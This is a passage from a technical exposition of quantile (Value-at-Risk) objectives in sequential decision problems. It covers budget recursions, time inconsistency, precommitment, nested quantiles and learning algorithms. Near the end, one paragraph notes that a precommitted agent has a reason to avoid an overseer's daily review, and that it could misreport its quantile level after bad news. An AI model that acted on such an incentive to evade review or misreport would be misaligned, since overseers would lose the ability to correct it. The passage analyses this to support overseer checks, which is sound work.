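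A greedy procedure finds the best division of the budget. The value of each next state is a step function of its level. It stays flat until the level is just large enough to exclude one more bad outcome, and then it jumps. The agent starts with every level at 0 and finds the next state with the lowest value. It raises that state's level to the next jump, which uses p_i times the increase from the budget, and repeats this until the remaining budget is too small for the next jump. Raising any other level first would waste budget, because the lowest value determines the result.

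In G, the best value is 10 at levels below 0.05 and 12 at levels from 0.05 up to 1. In B, it is 0 at levels below 0.80 and 20 at levels from 0.80 up to 1. With a budget of 0.09, the procedure runs as follows.

| Step | Level in G | Level in B | Value in G | Value in B | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise B | 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Raise G | 0.05 | 0.80 | 12 | 20 | 0.0875 |

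The lowest value is now the 12 in G. To improve on it, the agent would have to disregard G entirely, which would add 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 to the probability it has already disregarded. So it stops with a VaR of 12, the same answer as before.

The budgets 0.04 and 0.0875 also appear in the table of shortfall probabilities because the two methods compute the same relationship in opposite directions. F* gives the smallest budget that reaches each target, and v gives the highest target that each budget can reach. Either function, computed in full, therefore gives the best VaR at every level α. Li and colleagues' method has to compute every level, because the best value today may depend on tomorrow's values at any level.

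After moving, the agent continues with the level it assigned to the state it reached. In the example, the level starts at 0.09, then falls to 0.05 in G or rises to 0.80 in B. At 0.80, the agent accepts the gamble in B even though the gamble loses 1,000 four times out of five, which it would refuse to do at 0.09. The faulty recursion went wrong by keeping the level at 0.09 in both states.

The new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, average at most α, so the level can rise in one state only if it falls in another. Li and colleagues describe the level as a summary of the whole history. It tends to fall after good outcomes, which makes the agent more conservative, and to rise after bad ones, which makes the agent more aggressive. The levels need not be unique. The example leaves 0.0025 of the budget unused, and the agent could use it to raise the level in B from 0.80 to 0.85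 without changing any action.

### The correction for lower and upper quantiles

Li and colleagues set out to maximize the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the recursion above gives the upper one. A correct recursion for the lower quantile differs only in requiring Σ p_i q_i to be strictly less than α.

The earlier fair coin, which pays 0 or 1, shows the difference when α is 0.5. If the agent may use the whole budget, it can ignore the outcome of 0, which uses up 0.5, and the recursion gives 1, the upper median. If the agent must stay strictly below 0.5, it cannot ignore the 0, and the recursion gives 0, the lower median. The greedy algorithm as Li and colleagues print it returns 0 at α = 0.5, so here it finds the lower quantile they intended, while the formula does not.

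The difference appears only when α exactly equals the lower-tail probability that some improvement requires, but it can then be large. Suppose α is 0.0875 in the example. Gambling in both states gives a return of −100 or less with probability exactly 0.0875, so that policy has an upper quantile of 12 and a lower quantile of −100. An agent that maximizes the lower quantile would play safe in G and get 10. At the original level of 0.09, the two conventions agree on both the policy and the value.

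Hau and colleagues also explain why the recursion can choose the best action separately in each next state. For a fixed policy, the VaR is a maximum over ways to divide the budget, and choosing the policy adds another maximum. The order of the two maxima does not matter, so the agent can divide the budget first and then find the best policy for that division.

The last step is to find the policy with the highest minimum over the next states. A policy's choices in G don't restrict its choices in B, so the agent can take the best action in each. With levels of 0.05 and 0.80, the best actions yield 12 in G and 20 in B, so the minimum is 12. A similar recursion for CVaR has a minimum over divisions where the one for VaR has a maximum. The agent cannot always exchange that minimum with its choice of policy, so the CVaR recursion can fail.

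### Running time and rounding

If all rewards are whole numbers between −R and R, the total over T steps is a whole number between −RT and RT. Each staircase then has a number of jumps that is at most proportional to RT. Li and colleagues use this to bound the running time for a problem with S states and A actions:

O( A · S · T · max(RT, S) ).

The algorithm divides a budget A · S · T times, and max(RT, S) bounds the work of each division. With 10 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and rewards of up to 100, the formula gives 25 million elementary operations, up to a constant factor. If the reward is still random once the next state is known, RT becomes R²T in the formula. In tests on the row of positions, the time grew with the square of the number of steps and in proportion to the number of states. The ordinary recursion for the mean was faster because it stores one number for each state and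 date instead of a staircase.

If the rewards aren't whole numbers, the number of jumps has no comparable bound and can grow exponentially as the recursion works backwards. Li and colleagues suggest either rounding the rewards or storing each staircase only at, for example, 10,000 evenly spaced levels.

Rounding the rewards is the safer choice. If the agent rounds every reward down to a multiple of δ, the undiscounted total falls by at most Tδ. VaR is monotone, and adding a constant to the total shifts it by the same amount, so every policy's VaR also falls by at most Tδ. A policy that is optimal for the rounded rewards therefore has a VaR under the original rewards within Tδ of the optimum.

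Rounding the levels gives no such guarantee. Suppose the agent in the example stores values only at the levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. To count on 12 in G, it would have to assign G a level of 0.1, which would use 0.095, more than the whole budget. It would therefore play safe in G and settle for a VaR of 10. A finer grid makes such mistakes rarer, but the loss from a single mistake depends on the size of the missed jump, not on the grid spacing.

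Xia and Pan compared their policy iteration with the budget recursion, which they call value iteration, on random problems with whole-number rewards. They varied the number of steps, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward, and ran 12 trials for each setting. The average running times were comparable, but those for policy iteration hardly varied between trials. Its standard deviation averaged 1.2 across the different numbers of steps, against 59.7 for value iteration. Xia and Pan conclude that their method is usually more efficient, but these results are better evidence that its running time is predictable. The two methods also do different amounts of work, since value iteration finds the best policy for every level and starting state, while policy iteration finds it for only one of each.

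Getting every quantile level from one computation is useful in the HIV treatment model because a doctor who does not know how cautious a patient is can compare the advice at several levels without solving the problem again. The model divides CD4 counts into seven bands and follows patients from age 20 to 90. Li and colleagues found that older patients and patients with high counts should tend to delay therapy, as in an earlier model that maximized the mean. Older patients already have a higher risk of heart disease, and patients with high counts have less to gain from therapy.

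The results for all quantile levels can also show whether a quantile objective is worth using. Li and colleagues compared the best attainable quantiles with those of the mean-maximizing policy on random versions of the row of positions. In one version, the mean-maximizing policy fell clearly short only at the lowest quantiles. In another, it fell well short at most quantiles below the median, and in a third it fell slightly short throughout. When the gap is small, they recommend the mean-maximizing policy because it has the best mean and nearly the best quantile.

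### Why no method is fast in every case

The bound for whole-number rewards grows with the size of the rewards, not with their number of digits. If the rewards in the problem with 25 million operations had six decimal places, the agent could multiply them by a million to make them whole numbers, but the bound would rise to 25 trillion.

The difficulty appears in a simple case where an agent is offered gambles one after another. Each gamble it accepts adds a known amount to its return but carries a small risk of ending the episode with a huge loss. To achieve a VaR of z, the agent needs a set of gambles whose rewards total at least z and whose combined risk is at most α. Finding such a set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, but a table of all possible totals solves it quickly when the numbers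 are small, much as the two recursions do here.

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor showed in 2011 that maximizing the probability of reaching a target in a Markov decision process is NP-hard in general. Because of the equivalence between VaR and shortfall probability, optimizing VaR is also NP-hard in general. Xia and Pan cite a similar result for choosing a portfolio, which involves only one decision, so the difficulty does not come from planning over time alone.

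Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, obtained sharper results for processes that add up non-negative whole-number costs. They asked whether the total cost can satisfy a given condition with at least a given probability, when the input may contain very large numbers written compactly. They proved three results:

- With no decisions to make, the problem is PP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Even checking the shortfall probability of a fixed policy can therefore be difficult.
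- With decisions, but in a process that never returns to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.
- With decisions and no restriction on the process, the problem is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

If the date is part of the state, a problem with a fixed number of steps never returns to an earlier state, so the PSPACE result is the closest to the planning problem here. The EXP result covers conditions that can combine several bounds on the total cost, whereas a shortfall probability involves only one. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the unrestricted problem is equally hard with a single bound.

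These results are compatible with the fast running times in the experiments, which used rewards of at most 100. They imply that no method is both always exact and fast for rewards with many digits, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. An agent that can accept a small error in its VaR can round its rewards to avoid this problem. Both methods assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so an agent that must learn from samples needs other techniques.

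### Problems with no last date

If an episode never ends but the agent discounts later rewards, the agent can apply the budget recursion repeatedly, starting from a value of 0 everywhere. Li and colleagues proved that the values converge to the optimum, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ each time.

The optimal policy may still be more complicated than one that maximizes the mean. An agent that maximizes the mean of discounted rewards with no last date can always use one fixed rule that depends only on the state. Gilbert and colleagues give an example in which no such rule maximizes the quantile. The agent can take a sure reward of 1, after which it earns nothing more, or it can take a risk. With probability 0.1, the risk gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. Otherwise, it gives a reward of −1 and the agent earns nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α at 0.95,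 the quantile is 1 if the agent always takes the sure reward, 0.1 if it always takes the risk, and 1.9 if it takes the risk once and then the sure reward.

The restricted problem that Filar, Krass and Ross solved in 1995 is also endless, but the agent maximizes a quantile of its long-run average reward per step. As Xia and Pan explain, if the agent can get from any state to any other, this average tends to be the same however chance turns out, in which case every quantile equals the average. The quantile matters when the process can settle into one of several groups of states and never leave, because the average then depends on the group. Filar, Krass and Ross divided the process into such groups and used them to find the best quantile and a policy that attains it.

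In this setting, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The agent does not need to track a remaining target, because the rewards from any finite number of steps do not affect an average over an infinite future. The approach does not extend to total or discounted rewards, because early gains and losses permanently affect those totals.

Xia and Pan study another long-run problem, maximizing a quantile of the reward in a single period after the process has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. The probability that this reward is at most λ equals the long-run share of periods in which it is at most λ. Minimizing that share is an ordinary average-reward problem, so a fixed rule that depends only on the current state is again enough.

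Xia and Pan report that policy iteration is thousands of times faster than trying every target. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, policy iteration took 1,349 seconds, and they estimate that trying all 951,511 targets would take about 103 days. But trying every target is a weak baseline. The lowest attainable probability never falls as the target rises, so a binary search would need only about 20 targets. At an estimated nine seconds or so per target, it would take roughly three minutes, which is faster than policy iteration.

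They also applied the method to a small power network that has renewable generation and a battery and trades electricity with the main grid. The reward is the amount of power sold, which is negative when the network buys. With the best battery schedule for each level, the quantile was −1.6 at level 0.1, −0.6 at 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.9. So even under the schedule chosen for level 0.1, the network buys at least 1.6 units in at least a tenth of periods.

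## Why the best plan changes when the quantile is evaluated again

An agent that computes the best plan for a quantile objective may not want to follow it later. In the example with states G and B, the best plan at α = 0.09 is to gamble in both states. But if the agent reaches B and evaluates its options again at the same level, the gamble has a VaR of −1000 and the safe action has a VaR of 0, so the agent prefers the safe action. In G it would still gamble. Evaluating again gives the agent the same policy as the faulty recursion, and its VaR at the start falls from 12 to 0.

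### Reversals in every state

*Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018) defines a time-consistent policy as one whose planned decisions the agent will carry out. The plan to gamble in both states fails this test. Economists often test the preferences instead of the policy, and quantiles fail that test too. It requires that if two plans are the same up to today, and the agent will find the first at least as good tomorrow whatever happens, then the agent finds the first at least as good today.

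| VaR at 0.09 | Gamble in G, safe in B | Safe in G, gamble in B |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching G | 12 | 10 |
| On reaching B | 0 | −1000 |
| At the start | 0 | 10 |

Once the agent reaches a state, it prefers to gamble in G and play safe in B, but at the start it prefers the opposite plan. This cannot happen to an agent that maximizes the mean, because raising the means in both G and B also raises their average. With VaR, the two states share one allowance of 0.09 at the start, but when the agent evaluates again after reaching a state, that state gets the full allowance.

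Cheridito and Stadje (2009), in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, show that VaR is not time consistent and can therefore lead to inconsistent behaviour. The problem also occurs at higher quantile levels. De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, construct two payoffs whose ranking reverses in every state for any level between 0.5 and 0.75.

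*A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures in discrete time* (2016) describes a weaker kind of consistency that VaR does satisfy. If a plan's VaR tomorrow is at least 10 in every state, its VaR today is also at least 10, and the same holds for upper limits. This follows from the earlier result on mixtures, because today's return distribution is a mixture of the distributions in the later states. A reversal is therefore possible only when the ranges of the two plans' later VaRs overlap, as they do in the table.

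A coherent measure would not solve the problem either. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives an example of an agent who applies a coherent measure again at each date and still behaves inconsistently. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) reports the same problem for CVaR.

### Carrying the level forward

Li and colleagues reply that the usual notion of time consistency does not fit a quantile objective. In their view, the objective specifies a family of measures, one for each level, and the optimal policy switches between them as events unfold. An agent that keeps track of the updated level, such as 0.80 in B, never wants to change its plan.

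They support this with a theorem. If one policy's quantiles are at least as high as another's at every level in every state the agent may reach, they are also at least as high at the start. The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any monotone measure. A policy that is at least as good at every level is no more likely to fall below any given return. If this is true in each state, it is also true at the start, where the distribution of returns is a mixture of those from each state. The theorem also does not apply to the choice in B, where the gamble is better at levels of 0.80 and above and worse at all lower levels.

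The agent can keep its commitment by using the updated level of 0.80 in B, but this still conflicts with the judgment of someone who applies 0.09 there. The figure of 0.80 comes from B having been unlikely and from what the agent would have done in G, not from anything about B itself. Hau and colleagues (2024) set the new level at the smallest one that still lets the agent attain the value it was aiming for, which amounts to remembering the target of 12. To endorse the gamble, an evaluator who applies 0.09 in B would have to give weight to a state that can no longer occur.

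### Precommitment

An agent with a precommitted policy chooses a plan at the start and follows it even if it would choose differently on reevaluating later. In the example, it needs to bind itself only in B, because it would gamble in G anyway. Binding itself raises its VaR from 0 to 12, so at the start it would pay any fee below 12 to be able to do so. An investor can hand the money to a portfolio manager with instructions to maximize today's criterion, as He and colleagues suggest, though the manager usually charges a fee. A computer program can store the level or the target.

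An agent that reaches B and keeps its commitment to gamble has an expected return there of −796, compared with 0 if it plays safe.

In the HIV treatment model, the doctor reconsiders the treatment every six months. A patient who started with a quantile level of 0.10 and has had bad luck may now have a much higher level, and the precommitted policy may recommend a riskier treatment than a new doctor would choose by solving the model again at 0.10. To follow the policy, the patient would have to accept advice that depends partly on how well things might have gone.

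### Nested quantiles

The agent can avoid reversals by changing the objective. With a nested quantile, it applies the same level at every step to the value of the next step:

v_t(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ r(s, a, s′) + γ v_{t+1}(s′) ].

This is the recursion that failed in the previous section as a shortcut to the static goal, but here it defines the goal. Cheridito and Stadje proposed composing one-period VaRs in this way as a time-consistent alternative, and noted that the resulting measure is still not coherent. *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation* (2015) applies the composed measure to market losses whose volatility changes from day to day.

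In the published version of *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, De Castro and Galvao (2019) built a general economic theory on this recursion. Rostek's axioms had covered a single choice, whereas the agent in this model adds its current utility to the discounted quantile of its value in the next period. De Castro and Galvao proved in the working paper that these preferences are dynamically consistent, and that choosing one step at a time gives the same value as choosing a whole plan. The preferences are consistent because quantiles are monotone. If one plan has at least as high a value as another in every state in the next period, the quantile of its values is at least as high today.

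Even with the nested value, an agent can change its plan if it was indifferent between options at the start. In the example, B has a probability of 0.05, less than the level of 0.09, so the nested value at the start is 12 whatever the agent does in B. An agent that chose its whole plan at the start could therefore plan to take the gamble in B and then reject it on arrival. It avoids this only if it works backwards and makes each later choice using the preference it will have at the time.

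A more serious problem is that the nested value does not measure the quantile of the total return at the stated level. In the example, the nested value is 12 for a plan whose true VaR is 0. Over two steps, a nested quantile at 0.09 can exclude outcomes with total probability up to 1 − 0.91² = 0.1719. Over ten steps, the limit is about 0.61.

The nested quantile can also be too cautious. Suppose the agent enters a dangerous state with probability 0.10, and once there, has a 0.10 probability of disaster. The total probability of disaster is 0.01, but the probability at each step exceeds the quantile level of 0.09, so the nested value is the value of the disaster. No single level of the static quantile reproduces the nested one for all policies. The nested value also depends on how finely the designer divides time, since merging the two steps of the G and B example into one would change it from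 12 to 0.

Hau and colleagues (2024) found a nesting that does equal the static VaR. It uses α only for the outermost quantile and values each next state at a level drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the example, the value in G is then 10 with probability 0.05 and 12 otherwise, and the value in B is 0 with probability 0.80 and 20 otherwise. At the start, the chance of a value below 12 is 0.0875, so the VaR at 0.09 is 12, which matches the static VaR. But because this nesting reproduces the static objective, it also reproduces its reversals. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* proves that every time-consistent measure is a composition of one-step measures, so an agent cannot have both the static quantile and consistency in this sense.

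Economists also value the nested model because it separates people's attitude to risk, which the level alone determines, from their willingness to shift consumption over time. In the usual expected utility model, one function determines both. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, apply the nested model to saving and job search. They cite an experiment in which quantile preferences described 30% to 50% of people better than expected utility did. Recent work, including *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026), tries to estimate the level from data instead of assuming it.

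### A game between successive selves

An agent can keep the static quantile as its objective, accept that it will evaluate the quantile again at later dates, and plan around its own future behaviour. *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2024) traces this idea to Robert Strotz in 1955. The approach treats the agent at each date as a separate player, and a strategy is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from it while later players follow it.

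He and colleagues apply this to an investor who trades a riskless asset and several risky ones continuously up to a final date. The assets' expected returns and volatilities are known in advance. At every moment, the investor wants to maximize the α-quantile of final wealth, but controls only the next instant. The analysis covers strategies in which the amount held in risky assets is a linear function of wealth, plus a constant, with coefficients that may change over time. Within this class, the result depends sharply on the level:

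- Below 0.5, the only equilibrium is to hold no risky assets at all.
- At 0.5, which is the median, the investor sets a floor below initial wealth and invests in proportion to the cushion above it.
- Above 0.5, there is no equilibrium.

To see why low levels rule out all risk, suppose there is one risky asset with an expected excess return b and volatility σ, and every later self will hold none of it. If the present self holds an amount π for a short time ε, the α-quantile of final wealth changes by

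b π ε + σ π √ε Φ⁻¹(α),

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Let b be 4% a year and σ be 20%. Holding 100 for one trading day adds about 0.016 through the expected return, but at α = 0.40 the risk term subtracts about 0.32. Over short periods, the square root always makes the risk term dominate, so each self declines, however attractive the asset is over ten years. At the median, Φ⁻¹(α) is zero and the risk term disappears. Above the median it is positive, and close to the final date no finite holding is large enough.

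To maximize the median, an investor puts the Kelly proportion of the cushion in the risky asset, which is the proportion that maximizes expected logarithmic wealth. With these numbers and no interest, this proportion is b/σ² = 1, so an investor with 100 and a floor of 80 holds 20 in the risky asset. If wealth rises to 120, the holding rises to 40. He et al. use this pattern to explain why richer households keep a larger share of their wealth in risky assets. Their simulation of 3,000 households gave effects of roughly the observed size, but they had no data on how much returns vary between households, so they had to choose a value.

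They also compare the equilibrium with a precommitted strategy and a naive one, in which the investor continually switches to whichever plan is best at the time, without expecting to abandon it. Their formulas give these results over ten years, with a floor of 80 for all three active strategies.

| Strategy | Initial risky holding | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Never invest | 0 | 100 |
| Naive | 39 | 80 |
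| Equilibrium | 20 | 104.4 |
| Precommitted | 39 | 155.9 |

The naive investor does worse than one who never invests. This investor's holding grows from about twice the cushion at the start to 4.6 times with a year left and 64 times with a day left, and the median falls to the floor as the final date approaches. The precommitted investor ends with either 155.9 or 80, each with probability one half. If early losses make 80 the more likely result, the median recalculated at that point is also 80, and the investor has to resist switching to a new plan.

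The precommitted strategy caps wealth and can invest an arbitrarily large multiple of the cushion, so He and colleagues consider it less attractive than the equilibrium. These objections are reasonable, but they rely on criteria other than the median. The equilibrium also requires another criterion, because a lower floor always gives a higher median and the median therefore cannot determine the floor. He and colleagues suggest that the investor set it by naming a maximum tolerable loss.

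### Which response fits which situation

Suppose that, before chance chooses between G and B, the agent may take a sure return of 5 and stop.

| Agent | VaR it expects from continuing | Choice | True VaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 12 | Continue | 12 |
| Naive | 12 | Continue | 0 |
| Nested quantile | 12 | Continue | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | Stop | 5 |

Precommitment is best when only the final total matters, the designers care about the quantile as measured at the start, and nobody will revise the plan. Nested quantiles suit an agent that has to account for each period's risk separately, but their value should not be treated as a guarantee about the total. An agent that cares about the total but cannot bind its later choices should use the equilibrium approach, although at low quantile levels this may mean taking no risk at all.

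An overseer who re-measures the quantile each day may fall under any of these cases. If the overseer applies the 0.09 quantile again to the final total and can overrule the agent, they will stop the gamble in B. The agent should then expect 0 from continuing and take the sure 5. If the overseer instead judges the agent today by a low quantile of the figure reported tomorrow, the nested objective matches how the overseer evaluates the agent. Traders face a related problem when their firm renews a VaR limit, and *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* finds that some earlier criticisms of such limits do not apply in a dynamically consistent model.

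A precommitted policy can work under daily review only if the overseer accepts the updated levels. The overseer then needs a record of the whole original plan to check that the levels assigned to G and B together stay within the budget of 0.09. Without this check, an agent could announce a level of 0.80 after bad news and would have no effective limit.

The daily review lowers the VaR measured at the start from 12 to 0, so a precommitted agent has a reason to avoid the review. But the review also removes a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and raises the mean from −33.72 to 6.08. An overseer who cares about the size of losses should therefore not treat the reversal in B as an error.

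## Learning a quantile objective from samples

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from episodes, each of which gives one return. A single return is an unbiased estimate of a policy's mean, but locating the 0.10 quantile takes many returns. Two families of algorithms learn quantile objectives from episodes. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the quantile. Q-learning methods estimate how good each action is and derive the policy from those estimates.

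### A target that moves during learning

An early algorithm from Gilbert and Weng uses the link between VaR and shortfall probability. If the best attainable VaR were known, the agent could receive a reward of 1 for ending at or above that value and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates its estimate of an action's value after every step, would then find the policy. Since the best VaR is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess, called the target, and adjusts it during learning. After step n, it lowers the target by 1/n if the estimated chance of reaching it is below 1 − α, and raises it by 1/n otherwise. The value estimates change in larger steps than the target does, so the target stays almost constant while they adjust. This is a two-timescale method, meaning that it runs two linked updates at different speeds.

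Gilbert and Weng tested the algorithm on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, in which a contestant answers up to 15 questions and may leave with the money at any point. At α = 0.3, the estimated chance of reaching the target approached 0.7, and the target settled at the fourth outcome from the bottom. They did not report how the other 30% of games ended or prove that the algorithm converges.

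### The gradient of a quantile

Policy gradient methods suit large problems because the policy can be a neural network. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a method for quantiles, called QPO. Let θ be the network's parameters, F(z; θ) the probability of a return of z or less, f(z; θ) the density of the return at z, and q(θ) the α-quantile. If F is smooth, the lower and upper quantiles coincide, and

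F(q(θ); θ) = α.

A change in θ alters the left side directly, and also indirectly by moving the quantile. The two effects must cancel because the right side is constant, so

∇F(q; θ) + f(q; θ) ∇q(θ) = 0, and therefore ∇q(θ) = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ).

The gradient of the quantile with respect to θ is minus the gradient of the distribution function divided by the density, both evaluated at the quantile. Suppose a small change in θ lowers the probability of a return at or below the current quantile from 0.100 to 0.098, and the density there is 0.05 per unit of return. The quantile then rises by about 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04.

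The agent can estimate the numerator from episodes:

∇F(z; θ) = E[ 1{X ≤ z} · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t; θ) ].

The indicator 1{X ≤ z} is 1 if the return is z or less and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the steps of the episode and points in the direction that makes its actions more likely. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ. Two unknowns remain, the quantile and the density. QPO estimates the first and does without the second:

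1. Run an episode with the current policy and observe the return X.
2. Update the quantile estimate: q ← q + b · (α − 1{X ≤ q}).
3. Update the policy: θ ← θ − c · 1{X ≤ q} · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t; θ).

At α = 0.10, the estimate q rises by 0.10b after a return above it and falls by 0.90b after a return at or below it. The rises and falls balance when a tenth of the returns are at or below q. Leaving out the density changes the length of the policy step but not its direction, because a density is never negative. In practice, Jiang and colleagues divide by a rough estimate of the density to speed up learning.

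Both step sizes shrink over time, but c shrinks faster than b, so q can keep up with the changing policy. In Gilbert and Weng's algorithm, the target is the part that changes slowly, because it approaches the quantile of the best policy, while QPO tracks the quantile of its current policy.

Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, added convergence rates and a fuller analysis of a variant that reuses data for several updates. They tested both algorithms on investment and inventory problems and concluded that both beat existing methods on the quantile criterion. Their summary of these tests gives no figures for outcomes below the quantile.

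### What one episode contributes

QPO's two updates depend on a return only through an indicator, which is 1 if the return is at or below the current quantile estimate and 0 otherwise. The basic gradient for the mean multiplies an episode's direction by the return, while QPO multiplies it by the negative of this indicator.

| Return of the episode | Weight when maximizing the mean | Weight when maximizing the quantile |
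|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | −1 |
| −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −1 |

A shortfall of 0.1 and a loss of a million have the same effect on the policy. Suppose that in 1% of episodes the agent reaches a state with two actions. The first has a 50% chance of ending with a return of 9, the second has a 40% chance of ending with −1,000,000, and both otherwise end with 20. The second action is less likely to end at or below 10, so on average the updates make the policy choose it more often.

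The indicator also makes learning slow when α is small. In the basic algorithm, only episodes at or below the quantile change the policy, and at α = 0.01 that is about 10 episodes in 1,000. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict the indicator and subtracting its prediction. This makes learning more stable, but the update still does not depend on the size of a shortfall.

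### Plateaus, jumps and local optima

The gradient derivation assumes a smooth distribution function, which rules out returns that take only a few values. If a single return has positive probability, the distribution function jumps there, and the quantile can stay at that return while the policy changes. If no returns occur in some range, the distribution function is flat and the density is zero there, so a tiny change in the policy can move the quantile across the whole range.

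The earlier example with states G and B has both features. Suppose α is 0.09 and the agent always gambles in B but gambles in G with probability g. The chance of a return below 12 is 0.99 − 0.9025g, which stays above 0.09 until g reaches about 0.997. The VaR is therefore 10 for almost every value of g and then jumps to 12. While the VaR is 10, QPO's estimate fluctuates around 10. When the estimate is slightly above 10, the safe return of 10 counts as a failure, so the updates make gambling in G more likely. When it is slightly below 10, only losses count as failures, so the updates make gambling less likely, which largely cancels the first effect.

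Playing safe in both states is a local optimum because no small change in either gambling probability raises the VaR above 10, although gambling in both states gives 12. If the agent starts by playing safe in both states and increases only its probability of gambling in G, the VaR stays at 10 until that probability reaches about 0.84, then drops to 0.

Smooth returns would remove the plateaus but not the local optima. Jiang and colleagues state that QPO converges to the global optimum under conditions that include smoothness and suitable step sizes. But a smooth function can have several peaks, so these two conditions alone cannot guarantee that QPO will find the highest one. With a neural network, it is more realistic to expect a local optimum.

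Jiang and colleagues use policy networks that choose actions from the current state only. In the earlier example, QPO therefore cannot learn to gamble only after a reward of 0 unless the designer adds the reward so far to the state.

### Q-learning with a quantile level in the state

Hau and colleagues (2024) avoid this restriction by giving the agent a quantile level that changes as the episode unfolds. Their algorithm, VaR-Q-learning, estimates a value q(s, α, a) for each state, level and action. It relies on the quantile regression loss, which is the same penalty that makes quantile forecasts easy to score. For an estimate y and a sample X, with δ = X − y, the loss is

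ℓ_α(δ) = max( αδ, −(1 − α)δ ).

An agent that reduces this loss in small steps raises y by an amount proportional to α when the sample is higher than y, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − α when the sample is lower. QPO uses the same rule to track a quantile, and in both cases the size of the step doesn't depend on how far the sample is from y.

The other ingredient is the nesting with random levels from the previous section. The agent can apply it to samples, whereas the budget recursion requires the transition probabilities. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the recursion is

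(Bq)(s, α, a) = VaR_α[ r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ].

This works because taking a distribution's quantile at a uniformly random level is the same as drawing a sample from it. One observed next state and one random level can therefore be used in place of a sample of the future return.

A computer cannot store a value for every level between 0 and 1, so the algorithm uses J evenly spaced levels. Rounding each level down gives a lower bound on the optimal value, because the agent then ignores fewer bad outcomes than it is allowed to. Rounding up gives an upper bound. Hau and colleagues prove that the policy derived from the lower bound achieves at least that bound. In one inventory problem with 4,096 levels, the bounds were 967.60 and 970.08, and the policy scored 968.31 in simulation. A coarse grid can still produce a poor policy, as the G and B example showed, but the policy's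 value falls short of the optimum by no more than the gap between the bounds.

Quantiles are not always unique, so the estimates could keep moving among several correct values instead of converging. The convergence proof therefore uses a softened loss, which has a single minimum and depends on a small constant κ. The theorem requires that the agent keep updating every combination of date, state, level and action, with step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The estimates then converge with probability 1 to the unique solution of the softened recursion, even without discounting. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

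The soft loss makes the estimate somewhat sensitive to the size of losses again. With κ = 0.0001, a sample that is 1,000,000 below the estimate pulls it down about 101 times as hard as one that is 1 below, whereas under the original loss the two pull equally hard. A designer who wants a true quantile therefore needs a κ small enough that even the largest possible losses don't pull much harder than small ones. In a test with 256 levels, the learned values approached the exact ones for every κ that Hau and colleagues tried, including zero, which the theorem does not cover.

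### Results on seven problems

Hau and colleagues also compared policies on seven small problems at α = 0.25, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. They computed the VaR policy with the discretized recursion from known probabilities, so the comparison tests the recursion and how the agent updates its level, not learning from samples. The table gives the 25% quantile of the return over 10,000 simulated episodes.

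| Problem | Static VaR | Nested VaR | Distributional VaR | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffwalk | −9.11 | −86.10 | −9.20 | −9.72 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 202.49 | 234.75 | 234.60 | 232.31 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 | 956.57 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −20.00 | −18.21 | −2.95 | −4.12 |
| Population | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 |
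| Riverswim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

The static VaR policy was best or tied for best on all seven problems. Its advantage over the policy that maximizes the mean was about 1% in the inventory problems but much larger in riverswim and gambler's ruin. The nested policy did worse than the mean-maximizing one on five of the seven. In cliffwalk, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, it scored −86.10 against −9.72. With 100 steps, the nested objective can differ greatly from the static one.

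The main results do not include outcomes below the 0.25 quantile, so they do not show whether the worst quarter of episodes got better or worse. Hau and colleagues repeated the comparison at levels from 0.05 to 0.95, but they optimized a separate policy for each level, so the result at 0.05 does not describe the worst episodes of the policy optimized for 0.25.

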